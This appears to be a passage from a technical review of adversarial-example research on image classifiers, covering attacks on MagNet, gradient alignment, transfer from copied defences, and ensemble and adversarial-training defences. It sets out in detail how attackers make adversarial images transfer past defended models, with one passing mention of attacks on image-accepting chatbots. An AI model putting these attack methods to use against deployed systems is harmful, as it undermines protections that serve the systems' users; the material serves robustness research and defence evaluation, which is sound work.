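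The attack was weak in other ways. The published Carlini-Wagner attack handles a single network, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and kept only the reformer. They then set κ to 0 because MagNet relies on its detectors to stop high-confidence examples, and they thought it unfair to use such examples without them. This left each image right at the decision boundary of the classifier combined with one autoencoder, where a slightly different autoencoder could easily move it back. The attacker also used only one autoencoder at a time, although the argument for diversity is about whether an attacker can fool them all.

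With this attack, images computed with the wrong autoencoder succeeded 7.4% of the time against the reformer alone, while images computed on the undefended classifier succeeded 6.3% of the time against the full CIFAR-10 defence. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a copy of the defence helps an attacker little if the attack stops as soon as an image crosses the copy's decision boundary.

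### Attacking 32 copies at once

In their November 2017 reply, Carlini and Wagner kept MagNet's grey-box threat model. They gave the defender 16 autoencoders and trained 32 separate ones for the attacker. They used Meng and Chen's published code for MNIST. That code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so they rebuilt it from the description in the MagNet paper.

The attacker looks for an image x′ that the classifier will put in the chosen wrong class t after any of the local reformers, and that none of the local detectors will reject:

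minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓᶜ(x′) + d·ℓᵈ(x′)

The classifier loss adds up the usual Carlini-Wagner loss over all the local reformers Rⱼ:

ℓᶜ(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

The detector loss adds up the amount by which each local detector's score Dⱼ exceeds its threshold τⱼ:

ℓᵈ(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

A detector that already accepts the image contributes nothing to the second sum, so minimising that sum targets only the detectors that still reject it. The attack finds the constants c and d together by binary search.

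Carlini and Wagner allowed for differences between the copies and the target. They set κ to 1, so the logit of class t has to lead by 1 after every local reformer. They also made the local detectors stricter, with each threshold rejecting 1% of clean images, while they give the real defender's rate as 0.1%. An image that passes the local detectors should therefore have some margin on the defender's. The 0.1% is Meng and Chen's setting for MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they had allowed 0.5% for the reconstruction-error detector and 1% for the divergence detectors, so a defender who used those settings would have left the attacker little or no margin.

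| Dataset | Target | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended classifier | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended classifier | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The distortions are averages over the first 1,000 test images, each targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class. In a set of MNIST examples covering every pair of digits, the attack failed only once, when turning a 7 into a 6. MagNet increased the distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and expected tuning them to reduce the distortion.

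This is a much smaller increase than in Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on Grosse's detector, where the distortion rose from 2.05 to 5.3. In that attack the entire defended network was secret, whereas here the attacker has the classifier and lacks only a few small autoencoders, as in the attack on Metzen's detector. Carlini and Wagner did not report the distortion for an attacker who knows the real autoencoders, so we can't tell how much of MagNet's 37% or 50% increase comes from the defence itself and how much from the need to transfer.

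APE-GAN, a second defence in the same paper, suggests how a reformer can fail. It also cleans an image before classifying it, but with a generator (a network trained to produce clean-looking images from adversarial ones) instead of an autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly and always succeeded. Their adversarial images were on average 4.3 away from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 away afterwards, so the attack had found changes that APE-GAN made larger. They did not repeat this measurement on MagNet, but an attacker can follow gradients through MagNet's reformer in the same way.

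### What the attack means for the key analogy

A cipher's strength depends on its number of keys only if no attack works better than trying them all. Attacking many copies at once works better. None of the attacker's 32 autoencoders had to match any of the defender's 16, because an image that worked on all 32 usually worked on others that the attacker had never seen.

With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by one digit is as useless as any other wrong key. A separately trained autoencoder, however, closely approximates the defender's, because every usable autoencoder has to return clean images nearly unchanged, which limits how much they can differ. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes more generally that models trained by the defender's process may be similar to the target or quite different, depending on how much randomness the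 training involves, and that this affects whether attacks computed on them work.

Carlini and Wagner don't say whether they trained the defender's 16 autoencoders with the reward for disagreement. If they didn't, those autoencoders were less diverse than the ones Meng and Chen proposed, which the attack might have needed more distortion to defeat. But Meng and Chen had tested that kind of diversity only against an attack that targeted a single autoencoder and used no margin.

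In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender may reasonably keep information secret only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. MagNet's autoencoders could perhaps meet both conditions, since the defender can train new ones and the copy attack extracts nothing from the old ones. Keeping the autoencoders secret still gave little protection, because the attacker didn't need to know them.

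Some later defences kept the analogy and used far more keys. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018) gives each class a random string of bits and trains a network to output these strings instead of class scores. The system rejects any image whose output matches none of them. For ten classes, there are 511 usable ways to assign each bit, so the number of possible codes quickly becomes too large to search as the strings get longer. In the paper's tests on MNIST, the system rejected or correctly classified 95.7% of Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 and 94.1% at κ = 0.2.

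Zhao and colleagues computed those examples on an ordinary network, with a very small margin. Someone following Carlini and Wagner's method would draw many random codes, train a network on each, and attack all the networks together. The reported rates are weak evidence of how well that attack would work. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes another defence with a secret key, against attackers who know the architecture and training data and can see the classifier's outputs. For both designs, whether an image made with one key also fools a classifier using another matters more than the number of keys.

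### The recommendation, and the comparison behind it

Carlini and Wagner end their paper by advising people who propose defences to try adaptive white-box attacks before claiming robustness. They advise those who claim robustness only against grey-box attackers to compute adversarial examples "by using a copy of that defense as the source model". They argue that an attacker who does not know the exact parameters can still use a local copy, which gives a higher success rate than transferring from an undefended model.

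*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) supports the advice by pointing out that a defended model can pass the usual test simply because its weaknesses differ from the undefended model's.

Not everyone followed the advice. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), Carlini complained that DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing defences, had tested every defence with attacks computed on undefended models. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes MagNet as effective in grey-box scenarios. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a MagNet detector as a baseline, with a false alarm rate of 15%, 150 times the rate Meng and Chen allowed on MNIST.

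Testing with a copy is sound advice whenever a copy might succeed where other attacks fail. But to show that a copy raises the success rate, Carlini and Wagner would have needed to transfer an attack from the undefended classifier to their own MagNet for comparison, and they did not. Their success rates of 99% and 100% can only be compared with those implied by Meng and Chen's tests, 0.5% on MNIST and 6.3% on CIFAR-10, which came from different trained models and a simpler attack. If MagNet was weaker than Meng and Chen had reported, or if a better attack on the undefended classifier could also beat MagNet, the copy would explain less of the difference.

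### A better attack from the undefended model

Both turned out to be partly true. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, kept the oblivious setting and computed every attack on the undefended classifier. They changed only how the attack measures distortion. Their elastic-net attack adds an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

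minimise c·ℓ(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β·‖x′ − x‖₁

With β = 0 this is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. With β above 0, after every gradient step the attack restores the original value of any pixel that has changed by β or less, and reduces every larger change by β. The remaining change is concentrated on the pixels that matter most to the classifier, which Lu and colleagues think is why the images transfer better.

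They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and tried a range of values for κ. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack got past their MagNet at most 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The elastic-net attack succeeded up to 90% of the time on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, both with κ at 15. On MNIST, that value is in the range where MagNet's accuracy dips, a weakness that helped the elastic-net attack much more than the Carlini-Wagner attack. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports the same pattern in another oblivious test on MNIST, where MagNet resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack but did worse against the elastic-net attack, especially for κ between 10 and 20.

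Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, with suggestions from Meng. Adding two divergence detectors to the MNIST version reduced the best elastic-net success rate from 90% to 56%. Increasing the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack but not against the elastic-net attack, whose best success rate rose to 94% on both datasets. With both changes, the rate on MNIST was 66%. They also trained autoencoders to minimise L1 error instead of squared error, in case the training loss had caused the weakness, but these were vulnerable too.

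The original MagNet results were also hard to reproduce. Lu and colleagues used Meng and Chen's architecture and training settings but could not match the published MagNet's strength. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 86.9% accurate on clean images, against Meng and Chen's 90.6%. The same kind of attack from the same kind of source therefore succeeded 52% of the time in one paper and less than 20% of the time in the other.

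Another reimplementation of MagNet also did badly. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a substitute for the classifier from 150 images and the target's answers to queries, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel. With MagNet in place, accuracy on MNIST was between 46% and 76%, depending on the networks involved. In one of the eight combinations, accuracy was lower with MagNet (68%) than with no defence (80%). The change they allowed was at least 30 times the largest that Meng and Chen had used with this method on MNIST, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much MagNet's apparent strength depended on the choice of attack.

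### What remains of the copy's advantage

The attacks also had different goals. Meng and Chen used untargeted attacks, as did Lu and colleagues, while Carlini and Wagner used targeted ones. Meng and Chen chose untargeted attacks because they are easier, need smaller changes and transfer better, which makes them a harder test of the defence.

| Attack on MagNet | Source model | Goal | Success on MNIST (mean L2) | Success on CIFAR-10 (mean L2) |
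|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, run by Meng and Chen | Undefended | Any wrong class | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, run by Lu and colleagues | Undefended | Any wrong class | 10% (1.48) | 52% (0.13) |
| Elastic-net, run by Lu and colleagues | Undefended | Any wrong class | 90% (2.80) | 80% (0.81) |
| Modified Carlini-Wagner, run by Carlini and Wagner | 32 local copies | One chosen class | 99% (2.25) | 100% (0.45) |

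Copying the defence raises the success rate by more than 90 percentage points over Meng and Chen's figures on both datasets, but by about 9 points on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10 over the elastic-net attack. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from a weak baseline. Lu and colleagues concluded that an attacker does not need to know about MagNet to break it, which is largely right for the standard MNIST version.

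The copy still seems to have been the better source model, because its attacks succeeded more often at a harder goal and with less L2 distortion. On CIFAR-10, attacks from the copies succeeded 100% of the time with a mean distortion of 0.45. The elastic-net settings on either side of that figure averaged 0.38 and 0.54, and succeeded 75% and 77% of the time. On MNIST, attacks from the copies had a mean distortion of 2.25. The nearest elastic-net settings averaged 2.17, with 46% success, and 2.51, with 70% to 88% success.

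These comparisons are rough. The elastic-net attack partly minimises L1 distortion, so L2 isn't the fairest measure of it. Its averages also include only the images that succeeded. Some of Lu and colleagues' L1 distances for MNIST are smaller than the matching L2 distances, which is mathematically impossible, so their distortion figures may contain errors. Each team also trained its own classifiers and versions of MagNet.

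The elastic-net attack did better than the Carlini-Wagner attack because of where it put its changes as well as how large they were. Its images were further from the originals, but raising κ also increases the distortion of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and that attack never got past the MNIST defence more than 10% of the time at any κ up to 40. An attacker with local copies could use the same L1 term, but neither team tried the elastic-net attack on copies of MagNet, so it is unknown whether combining the two improvements would work better than either alone.

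## Why a copy of the defence is a better source model

The MagNet results suggest that a local copy of the defence makes a better source model than an undefended classifier, but they don't show why. The main reason is that a defence can change which direction the target is most sensitive to. An attack changes the image in the direction its source model is most sensitive to, so attacking a copy usually gives a direction closer to the one that works on the target.

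### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple rule for how much of an attack survives the transfer. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at the image x, and ĝ for the gradient of the source's loss. For a small change δ, the target's loss becomes approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g

The attacker doesn't know g, and therefore takes a step of L2 length ε along the source's gradient:

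δ = ε·ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Putting this step into the first line gives the increase in the target's loss:

ΔL ≈ ε·(ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε·‖g‖·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has ĝ = g, which makes cos θ equal to 1 and the increase ε·‖g‖. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that the transfer attack keeps. At zero the step does nothing to the target, and below zero it lowers the target's loss. The factor ‖g‖ belongs to the target alone, so no choice of source model can change it.

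High alignment rarely happens by chance. Two random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√784, or 0.036, so even a modest cosine between two networks suggests that they have learned something in common.

The rule assumes that the loss is linear. If the target's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error is at most βε²/2, a bound that grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature of the loss. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can hold for larger changes if the model is close to linear. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack recompute the gradient at each of many steps, so the angle at the original image is only a rough guide to the angles at later steps. A higher loss also does not always change the predicted class. The account fails completely for defences with misleading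 gradients.

### A toy example

Suppose an image has two pixels and the undefended classifier's score is 3x₁ + x₂. The defence discards x₁, so the defended score is x₂.

The undefended gradient is (3, 1). A step of length 1 along it changes the pixels by (0.95, 0.32), which moves the undefended score by 3.16 but the defended score by only 0.32, because most of the change goes into a pixel that has no effect on the defended score. If the attacker instead trains an imperfect copy of the defence, whose gradient points in the direction (0.2, 0.98), a unit step along that gradient moves the defended score by 0.98, compared with 1 for the best possible step. The copy's gradient is more than 11 degrees away from the defended model's, while the undefended gradient is 72 degrees away. The copy's error reduces the effect by only 2%, because the cosine falls slowly near zero degrees.

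The undefended model is an even worse source if the attack stops as soon as it fools that model. Suppose each model's score has to move by 1 to change its answer. A step of 0.32 is then enough to fool the undefended model, but it moves the defended model's score by only 0.1. With a higher confidence margin κ, the attacker would keep going, and a step of 3.16 would fool the defended model too, but with more than three times the necessary distortion.

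The example depends on the L2 norm. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of the source's gradient. Both sources' gradients are positive in x₂, so both attacks move the defended score by ε, and changing x₁ doesn't reduce the change to x₂. An undefended source is then worse only if it gives the wrong sign for pixels that affect the target's score. Studies that use different norms may therefore report different benefits from using a copy, even if they test the same defence.

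### What the undefended gradient leaves out

Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet follows a weighted sum of two gradients, one for fooling the classifier and one for passing the detectors. An undefended source model provides only the first, so a step along it raises or lowers the detector's score by chance. A longer step in the same direction may only make the image easier to detect.

Preprocessing changes the gradient itself. If the defence applies a function p to the image before the classifier C sees it, the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole system:

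∇(C∘p)(x) = Jᵀ·∇C(p(x))

J is the Jacobian of p, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. An attacker who uses the undefended classifier follows ∇C(x), which leaves out J and is computed at the original image instead of the processed one. In the toy example, J keeps x₂ and multiplies x₁ by zero.

The 3-by-3 blur that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 is a more realistic case. The blur leaves an even brightening of a whole region intact, but it shrinks a checkerboard of brightened and darkened pixels to a ninth of its size, because each square of nine pixels contains five changes of one sign and four of the other. An attacker who includes J avoids using distortion on patterns that the blur shrinks. For MagNet's autoencoders, J depends on the trained parameters, so a grey-box attacker has to estimate it by training a copy.

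Some defences have no separate component that the attacker could add to an undefended model. In adversarial training, for example, the defender trains the classifier on adversarial examples recomputed against the current network at every step. This changes which image patterns the classifier relies on, so an undefended model with the same architecture and training images can still be sensitive to different patterns.

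### Features that networks share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain transfer through these patterns. A feature f is any number computed from the image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

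E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks therefore learn similar non-robust features, and that an attack that reverses those features in one network also works on the others.

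They tested whether such features exist by training on images with wrong labels. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in some other class t, then labelled it t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. When they chose t at random, a new network trained on this set was 63.3% accurate on normal test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When every image of one class got the same wrong label, accuracy was 43.7%. This lower figure is more striking, because everything a person can see in those training images consistently pointed to the wrong class.

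To connect this to transfer, they made a mislabelled training set of the second kind with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. Five architectures is a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that networks could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, which would make the distinction between them less sharp.

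If adversarial training removes non-robust features from a classifier, attacks computed on undefended models should barely affect it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report results that fit this in *DVERGE*. They attacked groups of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, changing each pixel by at most 0.03. Attacks from undefended networks reduced accuracy from 77.2% to 73.2%, while a white-box attack reduced it to 48.2%. They did not test attacks computed on a copy of these groups, so the results show how weak the undefended sources were, but not how much stronger attacks from a copy would be.

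### Sources that are slightly robust

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied the robustness of the source model, using ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet to resist L2 changes of up to ε, from ε = 0 (ordinary training) upwards. They gave each of 1,000 images a wrong class to aim for and allowed each pixel to change by at most 16/255. When the target models were adversarially trained with ε = 3, examples from the ordinary source did not transfer. Success rose substantially as the source became more robust, as the feature account predicts.

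Their results on undefended targets are less convenient for the argument that a source should match its target:

| Robustness of the source (ε) | VGG16 | ResNet-50 v2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks made on a slightly robust source model transferred better to all four undefended targets than attacks made on an undefended source. Two of the targets, VGG16 and ResNet-50 v2, are convolutional networks like the source, and the other two, ViT and CLIP, are transformers. Part of a copy's advantage against an adversarially trained target may therefore come from mild robustness, which helps a source model generally, rather than from any match with the target.

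To find the reason, Springer and colleagues altered one image until it produced activations in the source's last hidden layer similar to those of a second image. They then measured how similar the target's last-hidden-layer activations were for the two images. With VGG16 as the target, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a source with ε = 0.1 and 0.33 for one with ε = 5. They think that slightly robust networks rely on features common to many networks, while very robust ones ignore too many of the features that undefended targets use.

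The way the source model is trained can also make attacks less successful. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), one change to the source's training cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 from 54.3% to 13.5%, with a maximum perturbation of 4/255.

### Measurements of alignment

Demontis and colleagues tested their rule on the simple task of telling the MNIST digits 8 and 9 apart. They trained targets on 5,900 images and sources on a separate 5,900, used several learning methods from logistic regression to small neural networks, and repeated the experiment ten times. Source-target pairs with better-aligned gradients also had more similar adversarial changes, and their transfer attacks came closer to the white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. A second experiment, which disguised Android malware by adding up to 30 features to each app,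 confirmed the main findings.

Simpler, more strongly regularised sources also transferred better than complex ones trained by the same method, even against complex targets, so the best source was not always the closest match to the target. These simple sources worked about as well when trained on only 20% of the data, which helps an attacker with little data. The targets were small models without added defences, so the experiment supports the rule about angles but does not show how much closer a copy's gradient is to a defended target's.

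Recent work still relies on the idea that attacks transfer better between similar models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that success depends heavily on the pairing of source and target, and that attacks transfer better between detectors with the same pretraining. It warns that a low success rate may reflect a badly chosen source rather than a robust target. Carlini and Wagner made a similar criticism of the usual test. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned a source to agree more closely with a second model. This improved transfer, especially between different architectures, but large architectural differences still limited it.

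A high cosine similarity can also mislead. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) studied attacks on radar and compared a ResNet-18's gradients with those of three other networks. One attack showed extremely high similarity, which the paper attributes to narrow regions where the source's and target's losses happened to coincide. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks chatbots that accept images. It proves from gradients alone that its method has an advantage, but the proof covers only a single step and assumes that the method's gradient suits the target better.

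### Why many copies work better than one

Let r stand for everything random in the defender's training, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. A grey-box attacker's problem is then to find an image that works on a typical result:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·E[ ℓ(x′; r) ]

The expectation covers all the defences that the recipe could produce. The attacker cannot compute it exactly, but can train K copies and use their average loss:

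E[ ℓ(x′; r) ] ≈ (1/K)·Σₖ ℓ(x′; rₖ)

Carlini and Wagner's attack on 32 MagNet autoencoders minimises a sum of this kind; using a sum instead of an average only rescales the constant c. With K = 1, the attack can exploit quirks of the one copy, much as a model trained on too little data fits the noise in that data. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives the same reason for attacking several source models together.

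A simplified calculation shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose that each copy's gradient, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part common to all copies and a part peculiar to that copy, and that the peculiar parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part. If any two copies have a cosine of a, the average gradient of K copies has a cosine with a new copy of

a / √( a + (1 − a)/K )

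Most of the benefit comes from the first few copies. With an illustrative value of a = 0.3, one copy gives 0.30, four give 0.44 and 32 give 0.53. The limit is √0.3, or about 0.55, because averaging removes the quirks of the attacker's copies but can't reveal those of the target.

Real gradients don't divide as cleanly into a common and a peculiar part, but the split has some support. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) makes the same division and cites earlier analysis that places the peculiar part mainly in fine, rapidly alternating patterns. Demontis and colleagues retrained each source on ten different samples of data and measured how much its loss on the same image varied. Attacks from sources whose loss varied more transferred worse. A single copy of such a source is a poor estimate of the average across training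 runs.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much networks trained by one recipe have in common. It counts how many different altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of networks. The experiment compared three groups trained on MNIST. The first varied only the random starting weights, the second also varied the data and training settings, and the third varied the architecture as well. When each pixel could change by at most 0.05, the third group required substantially more altered versions than the other two. This fits the idea that networks trained by one recipe share weaknesses, though some architectures may simply have been harder to fool.

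A follow-up experiment avoids most of that problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 varied networks and trained them further on 240,000 images of digits labelled by a single teacher network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the networks fell substantially, while the success rate against individual networks barely changed, which means the networks had come to share more weaknesses.

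### Training networks not to share adversarial examples

A defender could try to remove the common part. Several methods train an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions the defender averages, so that an attack on one member does not fool the others. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes this as one of two main directions in ensemble adversarial training. An early method, ADP, trains the members to assign different probabilities to the less likely classes. Another, GAL, reduces the cosine similarity between their gradients.

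Yang and colleagues thought that these measures missed the features responsible for transfer, and designed DVERGE to separate the features directly. For two training images x and s, DVERGE looks for an image z that is almost identical to s but produces nearly the same response as x in a hidden layer of member i:

minimise ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)‖², with no pixel of z more than ε from s

The result looks like s, but member i tends to give it the label of x. DVERGE then trains the other members to give it the label of s, and repeats this for each member in turn. Each network learns to ignore the non-robust features that fool the others, but can still use different ones.

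This worked well within an ensemble of three CIFAR-10 networks. Only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP and over 80% between two of GAL's members. It was less reliable in larger ensembles. In one ensemble of five, trained with a larger ε, 79% of one member's examples fooled one of the others.

Yang and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on the ensembles, first from ordinary ensembles and then from ensembles trained by the same method as the target. This is close to the matched comparison missing from Carlini and Wagner's papers, because only the source's training changed. The architecture, the distortion limit and the 30 attack attempts per image stayed the same. The table shows the target's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a better attack.

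| Target | Maximum change per pixel | Undefended sources | Copies of the defence | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 3 members | 0.03 | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 0.03 | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| GAL, 3 members | 0.03 | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| ADP, 3 members | 0.01 | 20.9% | 34.7% | 9.3% |

Compared with undefended sources, copies cut the remaining accuracy by about half for DVERGE and by nearly two thirds for GAL. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for undefended sources are averages over three runs, and slightly different accuracies on clean images suggest that the targets were not always identical, but the gaps are much too large to be explained by this. For ADP, undefended sources produce the stronger attacks, and Yang and colleagues suspect from other results that ADP obscures its gradients.

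DVERGE's low transfer between members gave less protection against copies because its training separates the members from one another but not from an ensemble that an attacker trains later. An attack that fools a whole copied ensemble must also reverse several sets of features at once, and these may include many that the defender's networks use. MagNet's reward for disagreement between autoencoders likewise separated them only from one another.

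*TRS* (2021) adds a theoretical reason why separating gradients is not enough. It proves upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on both the cosine between two models' gradients and the models' smoothness, meaning how slowly their gradients change. If the gradients change quickly, two networks can have perpendicular gradients at the original image and still have close decision boundaries. TRS therefore penalises both the cosine and the largest gradients it can find in a small region around each training image.

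The experiments support the need for both. Against white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 0.01, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE and 50.5% for TRS. In the first-order rule, a smaller gradient norm ‖g‖ protects the target whatever source the attacker uses. Some of TRS's strength may therefore come from members that are harder to fool, rather than from reduced transfer.

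On MNIST, TRS kept over 85% accuracy against attacks with a maximum change of 0.4 that were transferred from ordinary ensembles, while DVERGE kept 20.2%. DVERGE lost half of its remaining accuracy when Yang and colleagues used copies of the defence as source models instead. TRS's accuracy could fall in the same way.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested DVERGE, ADP and TRS in a different arrangement, in which the defender picks one of three networks at random for each input, as MagNet does with its autoencoders. None of the networks was robust on its own, so the defence relied on each attack failing on at least one of them. A white-box attack designed for random selection did better than a standard version of PGD against all three methods, and by a large margin against TRS and DVERGE. Low transfer between the networks made it harder to find an image that fooled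 several of them, but such images still existed.

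## When the undefended model is the better source

A copy of the defence gives the attacker a better direction only if the copy's gradient leads to images that fool the copy. With some defences it doesn't, and a standard attack on the copy finds few adversarial examples. An undefended model can then be the better source because its gradient is informative. This may be why copies of ADP, an ensemble defence, produced weaker attacks on it than undefended networks did. Adversarial examples still exist in such cases, and a better attack on the copy can often find them, so how useful the copy is depends on the attack.

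### Adversarial training with a single step

In adversarial training, the defender looks for network parameters that minimise the loss on the worst allowed change to each image:

minimise E[ max over δ of L(x + δ) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

Finding the worst change takes many gradient steps per image, which makes training on ImageNet slow. A faster version takes one step and treats the result as the worst case. Alexey Kurakin and others trained an Inception v3, a common ImageNet network, this way. Their single step moves every pixel by up to 16/256 in the direction that favours the class with the lowest predicted probability. The trained network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. The researchers concluded that it should also withstand attackers who lacked its parameters, because multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models.

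Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this conclusion was wrong. Single-step training can reduce the loss in two ways. The network can become robust to all small changes, as the defender intends, or the loss near each training image can become so curved that a single step no longer finds a harmful change. The training loss is low in both cases because the network's own gradient determines which adversarial examples it trains on.

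The measurements suggest that the adversarially trained network still has a large gradient, but one that points in a poor direction for a single-step attack. One step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the first step was almost unrelated to the direction that worked. The gradient's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

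An invented loss for one pixel shows how a steep gradient can mislead. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ changes the loss by

2δ − 0.03·sin(100δ)

The first term is the overall trend and the second is a small ripple. At δ = 0 the slope is 2 − 3 = −1, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss reduces the pixel's value. Reducing it by a full step of 0.0625 (16/256) lowers the loss by about 0.13, while increasing it by the same amount would have raised the loss by 0.13. An undefended model with the same trend but no ripple would give the right direction.

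### Direct and transferred attacks on these networks

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2 that they had trained in the same way. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified, so higher figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Adversarially trained Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 19.8% |
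| One step, computed on the target | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, computed on undefended networks | 35.2% to 36.3% | 30.3% to 31.0% |
| One step, computed on the other defended network | 35.9% | 25.7% |
| Random step, then one gradient step on the target | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps on the target | 58.3% | 41.6% |

Transferred attacks suggest that adversarial training helped much less than the direct single-step attack implies. The direct attack produced an error rate of 69.6% on the ordinary Inception v3 and a much lower rate on the defended one. Attacks transferred from two undefended networks of other designs produced error rates of 42% to 44% on the ordinary model and 35% to 36% on the defended one, a difference of about 7 percentage points.

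The defended networks were also poor sources of attacks on other targets. Attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for attacks computed on the defended version. This supports the view that training had weakened the attacks computed on the defended network as well as making the network resist them.

The random step is a simple repair. The attacker first moves each pixel up or down at random by half the allowed amount, then computes the gradient and uses the other half for a step along it. In the one-pixel example, the slope at either random starting point is about +5, so the gradient step now goes the right way. If the random step went the wrong way, the two steps cancel out; otherwise they add up to the full useful change. On the defended Inception v3, adding the random step raised the error rate from 26.6%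 to 64.8%. This also beat taking two gradient steps, so for this network a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient.

On MNIST, one adversarially trained network misread 3.7% of images altered with its own gradient and 29.3% of those altered with an undefended network's. Adding a random first step to the direct attack raised the error rate only to 17.1%, so the transferred attack remained stronger. The direct attack was stronger against a network that randomly ignored some input pixels during training, causing 11.6% errors compared with at most 8.9% for transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues think that ignoring random pixels varied the adversarial examples seen in training.

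### What this means for a local copy

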